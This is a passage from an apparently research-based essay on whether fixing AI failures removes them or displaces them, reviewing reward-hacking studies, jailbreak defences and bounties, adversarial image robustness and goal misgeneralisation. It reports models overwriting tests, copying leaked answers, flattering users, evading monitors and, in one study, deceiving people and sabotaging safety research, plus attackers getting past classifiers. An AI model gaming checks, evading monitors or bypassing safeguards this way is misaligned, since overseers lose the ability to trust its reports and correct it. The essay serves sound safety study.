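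The repair stopped the known exploit but did not undo two months of training that had rewarded such behaviour. The case is therefore good evidence that closing a loophole late can fail, but weaker evidence about loopholes that developers close before a policy has learned to use them. Rogero also reports a milder example in which the Qwen developers blocked certain actions on GitHub and their agents tried other commands to get around the block.

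Other developers have reported more success. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on several kinds of task at once. In one of them, CodeWorld, an agent adds features to existing software. In an early run, the agent recovered the answer from leftover copies of the finished code in 12.33 per cent of all attempts and 42.84 per cent of rewarded attempts. The team removed the leaked copies it had identified and protected the test files from tampering.

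Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the agent hacked after these repairs. The trained models' later test scores don't reveal the rate either, because a copied solution passes the tests just as an original one does. The case therefore shows that developers can find and remove a common source of hacks, but not that the hacking stopped or that no other hack replaced it.

The same project gives a fuller account of repairs to its office tasks, such as managing email and calendars. A language model helped grade these tasks, and it was too lenient about malformed tool calls, which are commands that the software cannot read. At training step 93, one attempt received full marks even though the software had rejected its calls 90 times in 144 turns. By step 95, every attempt used for training on these tasks contained rejected calls, and the reward soon collapsed. The team made three repairs,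 each time restarting from an earlier version of the model and keeping the previous repairs:

| New repair | Restarted from step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deduct 0.1 from the reward for each malformed call | 70 | Performance declined again at step 146 |
| Limit attempts to 50 turns instead of 150, and halve the text allowance | 130 | Reward collapsed again at step 187 |
| End the attempt with zero reward at the first malformed call | 170 | Training stayed stable to step 270 |

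The first two repairs failed because they were too weak, not because the policy switched to a different exploit. After the first, an attempt with a few malformed calls could still earn most of its reward. The last repair removed that reward completely, and training then stayed stable for 100 steps, compared with 76 and 57 after the earlier restarts. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the difference is modest and comes from a single run. The malformed calls also look more like recurring errors that the grader penalized too lightly than a strategy for earning reward.

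### Combining several fixes

A more systematic comparison of repairs comes from Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, who tested 13 finished models on tasks such as cleaning data and speeding up programs. The tasks had honest solutions but also offered shortcuts, such as reading a file that contained the answers or inventing the results of a skipped step. Thaman then tried four fixes, separately and together:

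| Fix | Runs with an exploit (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5 |
| Randomise intermediate results | 5.2 |
| Check each step | 4.4 |
| Restrict access to files | 4.1 |
| Protect the grader and apply stricter format checks | 3.8 |
| All four | 0.8 |

The exploit rate counts every type of exploit found in the logs, so a fix that only shifted models from one detectable exploit to another would not have lowered it. All four fixes lowered it, and together they reduced it slightly more than their separate effects would suggest. If each had independently stopped the same share of exploits as it did alone, about 1.3 per cent of runs would still have contained an exploit. The share of tasks that models completed successfully barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent.

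This is good evidence that fixes can complement one another, but the models did not train in the repaired environments so, unlike a policy in training, they had no chance to learn the exploits that remained. The software that classified exploits might also have missed new kinds. Separately, Thaman found that exploit rates rose in all 13 models when the honest solution became harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0 to 1.8 per cent, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 11.8 to 19.6. A repair that seems sufficient on easy tasks may therefore need to be tested again on harder ones.

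### Penalising a hack while training continues

Two studies tested what happens when the model keeps training, both using Qwen3-4B, a small language model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) left a loophole open and compared several ways to discourage the model from using it. In one environment, the model could overwrite the tests that checked its code. In the other, it earned some of its reward by flattering people in medical conversations. Models trained with the best interventions performed about as well as those trained without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. But results varied between training runs, so a single successful run is weak evidence that an intervention is reliable.

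*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports an even larger improvement from better monitors, which reduced hacking from 70–100 per cent to zero in medical conversations and in a biography-writing task where the model could earn reward by making things up. It also reports that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors. Adding easier problems to the training data sometimes reduced hacking, which fits Thaman's finding that models exploit shortcuts more often when honest work is hard.

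Zero is an impressive result, but the researchers designed each environment around one known type of hack, so the policy had little opportunity to switch to another once a penalty suppressed the first. These studies are therefore good evidence that developers can fix a known hack without sacrificing performance, but weak evidence about whether other hacks replace it.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared repairs in a simple number game. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also change the problem or the program that checks the answer. The researchers could always tell whether it had really solved the problem. They first trained several models on worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2 per cent of which cheated. After reinforcement learning, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated in 96 per cent of its answers.

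Every fix brought this model's cheating below 20 per cent, but some did much more damage than others. A strict instruction not to tamper with the tests cut its rate of real solutions to zero, while a milder one left it at about 40 per cent. With penalties, the model kept improving at the game. Removing the cheating examples before reinforcement learning began worked best, keeping cheating near zero and bringing real solutions to about 78 per cent.

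The penalties worked even though cheating still earned more than an honest failure. An honest solution earned 1 point, cheating earned between 0.25 and 0.75 depending on the penalty, and an honest failure earned nothing. The model apparently solved enough problems honestly to make cheating less rewarding than honest attempts. This repair required reliable detection of tampering. That was easy in the number game because any cheating involved changing a file, but many real hacks leave no such obvious evidence.

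Telling a model not to hack is less reliable. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a model hacked 80 per cent of the time with the original instructions. Adding "Please do not reward hack" reduced the rate only to 70 per cent. Asking the model to use methods the task's designer probably intended raised the rate to 95 per cent.

### Separate tricks or a general disposition

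A policy that hacks its reward may have learned a few separate tricks or a general tendency to get reward by any available means. If the tricks are separate, developers may have to find each one. A policy with the general tendency may replace a blocked trick with another, but a fix that weakens the tendency could reduce many kinds of hacking at once, including some that developers have never seen.

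Khalifa and colleagues found evidence of a disposition to cheat when they tested their models on ordinary programming problems. Among the Qwen2.5-7B solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that did so by cheating rose from 3 per cent before training on the number game to 38 per cent after it. The model had learned to disable the checking program in the game, but on the programming problems it copied expected answers into its code, so training had taught it more than how to disable the checker.

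Penalties in the number game also reduced cheating on the other problems. As the penalty increased, the rate fell from 38 to 15 per cent on one set and from 14 to 3 per cent on another. This is the opposite of the whac-a-mole effect, since penalising one kind of hack reduced a different kind that the penalty didn't cover. The repair was incomplete on the first set, where 15 per cent is still well above the original 3 per cent. The researchers used an AI model to identify cheating in the programming solutions, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial.

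How far hacking spreads also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent of the new ones. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 per cent of cases, while Qwen did so in under 5 per cent. A test that asks models to find exploits could therefore miss the most important difference between them, which is how often they hack without being asked.

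SocioHack also offers some evidence of general learning. Training on the real rule systems helped the policy find loopholes in the planted and invented ones. The best version of this policy found over 15 percentage points more of those loopholes than a policy trained directly on the planted and invented systems. That figure probably overstates the gain, because it comes from the best of several versions. It also reflects skill at finding loopholes more than willingness to use them against people's wishes.

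### When hacking spreads to other misbehaviour

The most worrying evidence of a general disposition comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). They gave a model documents describing reward hacks, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic used for its real models. As the model learned to hack, it also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, although the hackable tests had not rewarded any of these behaviours.

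Anthropic then trained the model on human feedback to make it behave safely. According to Rogero, this removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. The patch worked only in the situations that the safety training covered. Developers who tested the model only in conversation would have thought they had fixed the problem, even if the model was not trying to hide anything. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the hacking in the first place.

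Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is allowed, also worked, although it doesn't close any loopholes. In Anthropic's experiments, the model still learned to hack but didn't develop the wider misbehaviour. Inoculation is therefore useful when developers suspect that an environment has loopholes they haven't found. A ban can also push the model to find another route, which inoculation avoids because it doesn't block anything.

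Khalifa and colleagues tested inoculation for a different purpose, to see whether a model would stop hacking once they removed the permission to hack. Cheating almost disappeared, but the model solved fewer problems early in training and only partly recovered. Rogero notes that inoculation has gaps and that researchers do not fully understand why it works. Later work found that common interventions can leave misalignment hidden until something in the context triggers it. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend inoculation as one of several layers of defence.

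Learning to hack does not always lead to wider misalignment. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a varied set of hackable coding tasks without first giving them documents about hacks. Both learned to hack and sometimes did so on unfamiliar tasks. But the training made essentially no difference to their results on six tests of wider misalignment taken from Anthropic's work. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them, rather than a generally bad character or a strong drive for reward.

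The models' behaviour on new tasks supports this interpretation. They often tried the first exploit they thought of and gave up if it failed, even when a little exploration would have revealed an easy one. A model strongly driven to get reward by any means would probably have searched harder. The researchers also tried the reverse of inoculation, telling a model partway through training that hacking was forbidden and a sign of misalignment. Hacking dropped briefly, then returned because it still earned more reward. Learning to ignore the instruction did not make the model misbehave more widely.

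Several differences could explain why Anthropic's model changed so much more. The documents it was given may have taught it to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a bad character, whereas Kimi and GPT-OSS discovered their hacks by trial and error. Both of those models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them directly on examples of insecure code. Almost all the tasks in the newer experiment involved software, and longer training might have produced a more general drive. When the UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's work with open models, the models hacked consistently but showed only occasional signs of wider misalignment.

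A model that has learned a set of tricks is less alarming than one disposed to deceive, but it can still get around a series of patches. In one of the newer experiment's environments, the researchers made many of the tests impossible to overwrite, expecting that GPT-OSS would have to reason about each problem to get around them. Instead, it learned to tamper with the program that ran the tests, a single trick that worked on every problem.

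## Patching jailbreaks as they are found

GPT-OSS got around the protected tests because training kept rewarding it for passing them. With jailbreaks, people look for the workarounds, and they can keep looking after a patch. A defence built from known attacks is therefore much more useful if it also stops new ones.

### Several kinds of attack on image classifiers

Researchers first met this problem in image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the classifier on pictures with the same kind of alteration and the correct labels. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked whether one network could resist several kinds of alteration.

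Two of the kinds they studied are types of noise. Spread-out noise can change every pixel, but only by a little. Concentrated noise has a limit on the total change, so it can alter a few pixels a lot.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in one simple task, no classifier can resist both spread-out and concentrated noise. Each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label, and many weak features that lean only slightly towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, which average +0.02 when the label is +1. Suppose also that spread-out noise can change each feature by 0.04, while concentrated noise can make a total change of 2. The table shows what happens to a typical input labelled +1. A negative number means a wrong answer.

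| Rule | No noise | Spread-out noise | Concentrated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the strong feature | 1 | 0.96 | −1 |
| Add up the weak features | 200 | −200 | 198 |

Each rule works under one kind of noise and fails under the other. According to the theorem, no other rule can average less than 50 per cent error across the two, which a classifier could match by always giving the same answer. Training against both kinds of noise can't solve the problem because no feature survives both, whereas in Alavi's model the core feature survives all the edits, so developers can cover every shortcut.

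The results are less extreme on real pictures. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker can use whichever of two kinds of alteration works on each picture. The last row gives the best accuracy one network could reach if resisting one kind didn't make it harder to resist the other.

| Trained against | Spread-out or concentrated noise (%) | Spread-out noise or small rotations and shifts (%) |
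|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spread-out noise only | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| The other kind only | 53.1 | 0.0 |
| Both kinds | 61.1 | 65.7 |
| Best possible without a trade-off | 66.2 | 71.0 |

Training against both kinds worked better than training against either one alone, and came within about five points of the limit. The experiment could hardly have shown that a single patch increases vulnerability to the other kind, because the undefended network had almost no resistance to lose. Tramèr and Boneh cite earlier work in which such increases occurred.

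They had less success with handwritten digits. A network trained against three kinds of noise reached only about 50 per cent accuracy, partly because it had learned to defeat the program that generated its training attacks, and other programs could still fool it. Resisting each kind of alteration separately also did not always protect a network against combinations. On CIFAR-10, mixing noise with rotation lowered the accuracy of the network trained against both from 65.7 to 56.0 per cent.

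### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

By 2024, attackers had publicly broken several new defences for language models within hours of their release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) suggested that developers should learn to fix each new jailbreak quickly instead of relying on a perfect defence.

Their method starts with one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak. A language model summarises how each example works, then makes 1,000 attempts per type to write similar jailbreaks for other forbidden requests. The researchers train a filter on these imitations, mixed with harmless requests, to block jailbreaks before they reach the main model.

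Averaged over three models, the filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by 99.6 per cent, and that of variants it had not been trained on by 93.6 per cent. Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was about 12 per cent when the filter was trained only on the original examples and 1.3 per cent when it was trained on the imitations too. A simpler defence that searched for telltale text patterns also did well on attacks of the same types, but was much weaker against the variants. In SocioHack, too, patches that addressed an exploit's wording left its mechanism available.

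These results are good evidence that developers don't need a separate patch for every jailbreak. But the filter had seen an example of each of the six types, so the results are little evidence of how it would handle a new type. The researchers also chose the variants in advance, and nobody was trying to get past the patched filter.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a more realistic test of the same method. The company took about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an early version of its safeguards, and split them by date. Training on imitations of the earlier prompts reduced the success rate of the later ones from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. But the later attackers were also working against the old safeguards, so they had no chance to adapt to the new ones.

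The patch also raised the rate of false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions, from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Anthropic thought that more examples of harmless biology could probably correct this.

Speed matters because a patch can't undo harm already done. Anthropic could train a new filter in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in one or two hours, but releasing it could take days. Peng and colleagues expect rapid patching to work best when each failure does little damage, and consider it inadequate on its own if a single answer could cause serious harm. Anthropic's safeguards rest on a similar assumption, that a non-expert developing a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company acknowledges that its protection is weaker if a little help is enough.

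### Describing what is forbidden

A defence can also start from the content that developers want to block. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tried this in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) after finding that training a model on successful attacks did not reliably protect it in new settings, such as code instead of ordinary text. They listed forbidden and permitted topics in what they called a constitution, which is separate from the one that describes how Claude should behave. Its rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow a model to explain school chemistry but not to help someone obtain restricted chemicals.

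A language model used the rules to write training examples for two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the main model produces it. The team also rewrote the examples with a range of jailbreak techniques, so the method still partly uses known attacks.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict for normal use.

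Many of the most successful reports exploited the automatic grading instead of defeating the classifiers, for instance with very long answers that happened to include details the grader checked for. The attackers found an easier way to get the bounty, much as a policy finds an easier way to get reward.

Sharma and colleagues tested a later, more practical version on attacks that included techniques absent from its training. The classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by 23.7 per cent. This is some of the best evidence that a defence can stop unfamiliar jailbreaks, although the attacks came from a fixed collection rather than from people trying to break the new version.

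People eventually found universal jailbreaks for classifiers of this type. In a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the first question and four got past all eight. Those four took about 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33.

### The second generation

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the original design, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addressed them by changing how the system worked. The new classifier judges each answer together with the request that led to it, so it can recognise harmful content that would look innocent by itself. This required more compute, which the team then reduced by running a lightweight first check on every exchange and sending only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first check uses the main model's own activations and passes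 on about 5.5 per cent of traffic.

The table compares four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative running cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
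| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Final version | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

Robustness appears to have improved while the cost fell sharply, but the tests found too few vulnerabilities to rank the three newer systems. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have uncovered about 1.7 serious vulnerabilities, so finding one in the final version is not clearly an improvement. The questions and bounties also changed between some of the tests.

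Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours of attacks. Nobody found one for the two-stage version during its bounty programme either, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Whether attackers find a universal jailbreak therefore depends partly on who they are and what tools they have.

### Defences in late 2026

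A case from June 2026 shows how patching works on a released model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got around those safeguards and used Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. When the US government learned of this, it restricted foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

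Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and restored access to Fable on 1 July. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the jailbreak had given attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. The 99 per cent figure doesn't show how well the classifier stops other techniques.

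Anthropic relies on a safety margin to limit the damage from jailbreaks it hasn't seen. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that only slightly weakens the classifiers will usually unlock something harmless. The company says no one had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June, but that making any model completely robust is probably impossible. It aims to find and fix the serious jailbreaks before malicious people can use them.

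That aim requires a way to decide which jailbreaks are serious. In a draft scale, Anthropic rates them from 0 to 4 by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, and how easy they are to use and to obtain. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell would have rated highly in December 2021 but would rate zero now, because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

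The false alarms can also be corrected. Anthropic later updated Fable 5's biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests than it had at launch.

Even so, on 30 November the company paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also announced a six-week delay to its next model, which it might extend if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause supports the pessimists' concern about speed, but it also gives developers more time to improve their defences between models.

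Most of these measurements come from Anthropic, which has an interest in its safeguards looking effective. Gray Swan's outside tests of Google's and OpenAI's models are less reassuring, because some single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded.

### An adversary outside the model

When an UrbanCars classifier lost the background cue and made more errors because of the object, the increase came from what the network had learned. The cause is less obvious when a new jailbreak appears after a patch. The patch may have created the weakness, or the weakness may have existed from the start and someone found it only because the patch blocked an easier attack.

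The defence experiments show little evidence that blocking one kind of jailbreak makes a model more vulnerable to another. In Peng and colleagues' tests, training on one example of each type reduced the success of unseen variants. Adding a separate filter leaves the main model unchanged, so it doesn't weaken the model's training to refuse. The new errors these patches cause are mostly refusals of harmless requests. These refusals limit patching, because a model could block every jailbreak by refusing every request.

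The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument applies to people looking for jailbreaks, so they will probably keep finding some. But a steady number of new jailbreaks doesn't prove that the defences have stopped improving. Suppose attackers make a million attempts a month and find ten serious vulnerabilities. If a patch halves their success rate and they respond with two million attempts, they will still find ten. The number could also fall because attackers lost interest, even if the model was no harder to break.

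The number of vulnerabilities found per attempt is a better measure, but it depends on the attackers' skill. In 2025, Anthropic pointed out that people had little experience attacking models guarded by classifiers and would probably improve with practice. Defenders would improve too, and the company did not claim to know which side would improve more.

Human attackers, unlike a policy in training, can decide that looking for a jailbreak isn't worth their time. Anthropic calculated that its top bounty of $26,000 would pay a skilled person about $520 an hour if a universal jailbreak took 50 hours to find. A defence that doubles the time needed may deter many attackers even if some jailbreaks still work. It will do less to stop a well-funded group, or anyone who can copy a published jailbreak.

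It may therefore be acceptable for jailbreaks to continue, as long as serious failures are rare and brief. In May 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than 10–20% of days. That estimate excludes jailbreaks that people keep secret. That rate could become harder to achieve as AI takes over more of the search for jailbreaks, because attackers could make many more attempts without spending more of their own time.

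## Whether varied training data removes many shortcuts together

Most patches respond to a failure that someone has found. Varied training data can also weaken shortcuts that nobody has noticed, because many features vary at once across examples from different places and conditions.

Suppose a classifier's training pictures contain three shortcuts for "cow": grass, ear tags and a photo agency's watermark. Each matches the label in 90 per cent of pictures, while the cow's shape matches it in 97 per cent. Under Alavi's formula, which treats the cues as independent, each shortcut has a salience of 2.2 and the shape has 3.5. In the worst case, where every shortcut points to the wrong label, the classifier is right only if the shortcuts' saliences add up to less than 3.5.

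The developer could randomise the grass, or collect pictures from many more farms and agencies so that each shortcut matches the label only 73 per cent of the time.

| Training pictures | Grass | Ear tags | Watermark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Grass randomised | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Many farms and many agencies | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Many farms but one agency | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.2 |

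Randomising the grass alone doesn't bring the total below 3.5. The varied pictures do, without fully removing any shortcut, and they work even if the developer doesn't know about the ear tags. But if all the new pictures come from one agency, the watermark keeps its full weight and the worst case still fails. In Alavi's test with eight marks, covering four similarly gave no protection against the other four.

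### Moving the coin

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had trained on 100,000 different levels. The obstacles and enemies varied, so the agent learned to get past them, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. The variety made the agent more skilful without teaching it that the goal was to reach the coin.

Langosco and colleagues tested what the agent had learned by making the end wall passable. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. The part of the system that predicts reward had instead learned to give its highest values to positions at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

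Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced how often the agent ignored it, and raising the share to 3, 6 and 11 per cent reduced this further. These levels were the only ones that distinguished getting the coin from running right.

Counting collected coins would understate the original problem. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the end got a randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, because the coin was often in its way. That was only 3.63 percentage points better than the paper's baseline, and the difference may just reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

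The training levels don't have to include every position where the coin might appear. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in a level. Although it had never seen a coin in the middle of a level, enough of the training coins were away from the end wall that it stopped treating the wall as the target.

The share of training levels that must separate the proxy from the intended goal depends on the task. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained agents in three maze games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, a game of keys and chests, chests are plentiful in training but scarce in the test. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned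 the intended goal in the dish game when about 1 per cent of levels separated the cheese from the dish. The other two games needed about 10 per cent of levels to separate the proxy from the goal.

A small share of varied levels may not be enough to remove a shortcut. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 point and is away from the corner in 1 per cent of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages at least 0.99, while a perfect mouse averages 1. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can produce either mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

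They also tested a remedy that doesn't require anyone to know what the agent has mistaken for the goal. It relies on regret:

regret in a level = best possible average reward − the agent's average reward

The corner-seeking mouse's regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and up to 1 point when it is elsewhere. A program that keeps choosing high-regret levels will therefore train the mouse mostly on the levels that expose its mistake. In theory, an agent with nearly the lowest possible worst-case regret will do nearly as well as possible on any mix of the available levels.

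In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when 1 per cent of levels were unusual, a tenth of the share that random drawing needed. The best method also made altered copies of high-regret levels. Given the exact best score for each level, it worked in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was unusual.

When the method had to estimate the best possible score from the highest score the agent had ever achieved, it did worse than drawing levels at random in the keys-and-chests game. The agent rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so its estimated regret was small in the levels where it had most to learn. If no training level separated the two goals, the method had no useful level to choose unless it could create one by altering others.

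This is encouraging for the optimists, because the search finds useful exceptions without a list of known proxies. But these are small games with exact rewards, while in the open-ended work that worries pessimists, the best possible score is usually unknown.

### Pictures from the web

Web collections are far more varied than ImageNet, so networks that learn from them might rely less on any one shortcut. Li and colleagues tested several such networks. SEER learned from a billion Instagram pictures and SWAG from 3.6 billion, and both then trained on ImageNet. CLIP learned to match web pictures with their captions. They tested CLIP "zero-shot", meaning it picked the class name that best fitted each picture without training on ImageNet.

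The table uses the same measures as the earlier ImageNet comparison. Lower is better for every measure except ordinary accuracy. RegNet and ViT are network designs, and ViT-L is a larger version of ViT-B.

| Network and training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Watermark gap | Carton gain | Restyled gap | Rendition gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet, ImageNet only | 80.9 | 14.2 | 32 | 69.3 | 52.4 | 6.4 |
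| RegNet, SEER | 83.4 | 6.5 | 18 | 73.0 | 50.4 | 7.1 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet only | 81.1 | 6.7 | 26 | 62.6 | 50.4 | 5.4 |
| ViT-B, SWAG, last layer retrained | 81.9 | 7.8 | 18 | 67.3 | 19.8 | 10.4 |
| ViT-L, ImageNet only | 79.7 | 6.1 | 34 | 61.4 | 53.2 | 6.5 |
| ViT-L, SWAG, whole network retrained | 88.1 | 3.2 | 20 | 63.5 | 12.3 | 2.9 |
| ViT-L, CLIP, OpenAI's data | 76.6 | 4.5 | 12 | 61.3 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
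| ViT-L, CLIP, LAION data | 72.8 | 4.9 | 12 | 56.9 | 8.4 | 4.5 |

The clearest displacement is in the smaller SWAG network, which had only its last layer trained on ImageNet. Its rendition gap was 30 points narrower than the ImageNet-only network's, but its background gap was almost twice as wide. When the whole network was trained on ImageNet, the background gap was only 4.4 points, so the outcome depended on more than the web pictures.

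Other increases are less convincing, since the restyled gap can widen simply because a network has improved on ordinary pictures. The larger SWAG network, for example, has a wider restyled gap than its ImageNet-only counterpart even though it got more of the restyled pictures right (about 25 per cent, compared with 18 per cent).

The same measure makes CLIP look better than it is. Every gap was narrower than in the ImageNet-only network, so CLIP did not show the whac-a-mole effect in this comparison. But CLIP got only about 15 or 16 per cent of the restyled pictures right, slightly fewer than the ImageNet-only network. Its restyled gap was narrower, or about the same, only because its ordinary accuracy was lower. The rendition gap is much stronger evidence, since it was more than 40 points narrower.

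CLIP also kept the watermark shortcut, with a carton gain of 12 points. Li and colleagues found that many pictures of cartons in LAION, a public web collection, also carry watermarks, which is the likely reason. The watermarks in ImageNet name carton factories or their staff, so the shortcut probably comes from how sellers present their goods online. A larger CLIP model trained on two billion LAION pictures instead of 400 million had a gain of 16 points. The extra pictures also came from the web and apparently did not break the link between cartons and watermarks.

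### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in several ways, so its narrower gaps don't by themselves show that varied pictures helped. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, separated the possible causes. They used a measure that allows for differences in ordinary accuracy:

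effective robustness = accuracy on new pictures − accuracy expected of an ImageNet-trained network with the same ordinary accuracy

On ImageNetV2, a newer set of test pictures, most ImageNet-trained networks lose about 12 points of accuracy and CLIP loses about 6. A CLIP model that scores 75 per cent on the original ImageNet test would therefore score about 69 per cent on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet-trained networks with the same original score would get about 63. This 6-point difference is the CLIP model's effective robustness.

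Fang and colleagues tested whether captions were responsible for the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP by recovering the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one network to match the pictures with that text and another to predict the usual class labels. The two were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than CLIP.

They then tried the reverse, using varied pictures with almost no language. They first trained a network on 15 million Flickr pictures without captions. They then trained it on labels found by searching the captions for class names, which yielded labels for only 11 per cent of the pictures. The network's accuracy on the new kinds of picture averaged 18.8 per cent, against 19.9 per cent for a CLIP model trained on the same collection with all its captions. The network's ordinary accuracy was also about two points lower, so its effective robustness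 was similar.

Neither changing the wording of the class descriptions nor using CLIP's style of training on ImageNet made much difference to effective robustness. Earlier work had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so dataset size alone can't explain differences in effective robustness.

These experiments are strong evidence that the choice of pictures matters more than the captions. They are weaker evidence that diversity is what matters, because the team compared whole collections that differ in many ways. For example, the Flickr pictures might look more like the test pictures. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), a follow-up, still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question and pointed out that Fang and colleagues had studied models with low accuracy.

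Good average performance on new pictures can also hide a particular shortcut, as in the carton example. CLIP also showed the whac-a-mole effect in Alavi's tests with bird photographs, both when the whole network was trained on the patched pictures and when only its last layer was.

### Rewriting sentences in many ways

Alavi also compared breadth with selection on a language task, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Models often learn to predict that it does when the sentences share most of their words. HANS, a set of difficult test sentences, reveals this shortcut. For example, "the doctor thanked the lawyer" doesn't follow from "the lawyer thanked the doctor", although the words are the same.

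Alavi used 12 kinds of rewriting that should leave the answer unchanged. Training on all 12 scored 64.7 per cent on HANS, compared with 59.0 for ordinary training. Three methods that tried to pick the useful kinds scored 62.8, 62.4 and 62.3. The method that looked for patterns in the model's mistakes found only differences of style, so training on all 12 avoided the risk of choosing badly.

The gain is modest. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, and the full set removed only about one in seven of the original errors. It beat the best selection by less than two points. The result supports broad training when nobody can tell which edits matter, but it gives no reason to think that the 12 kinds of rewriting covered the main shortcuts.

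The bird photographs gave the opposite result. Random edits from the available collection brought worst-group accuracy to only 76.3 per cent, compared with 98.2 when PEEL chose and checked the edits with the same budget. There were only two strong shortcuts to cover, and most of the random edits were harmless changes or faulty bird swaps.

### Broad safety training for language models

The best evidence that varied training data can reduce several failures in a language model comes from Anthropic's work on blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes. Nearly all the environments Anthropic used to train Claude 4 to be harmless were chats without tools. The model behaved much worse in the tests, where it worked as an agent with access to email and other software.

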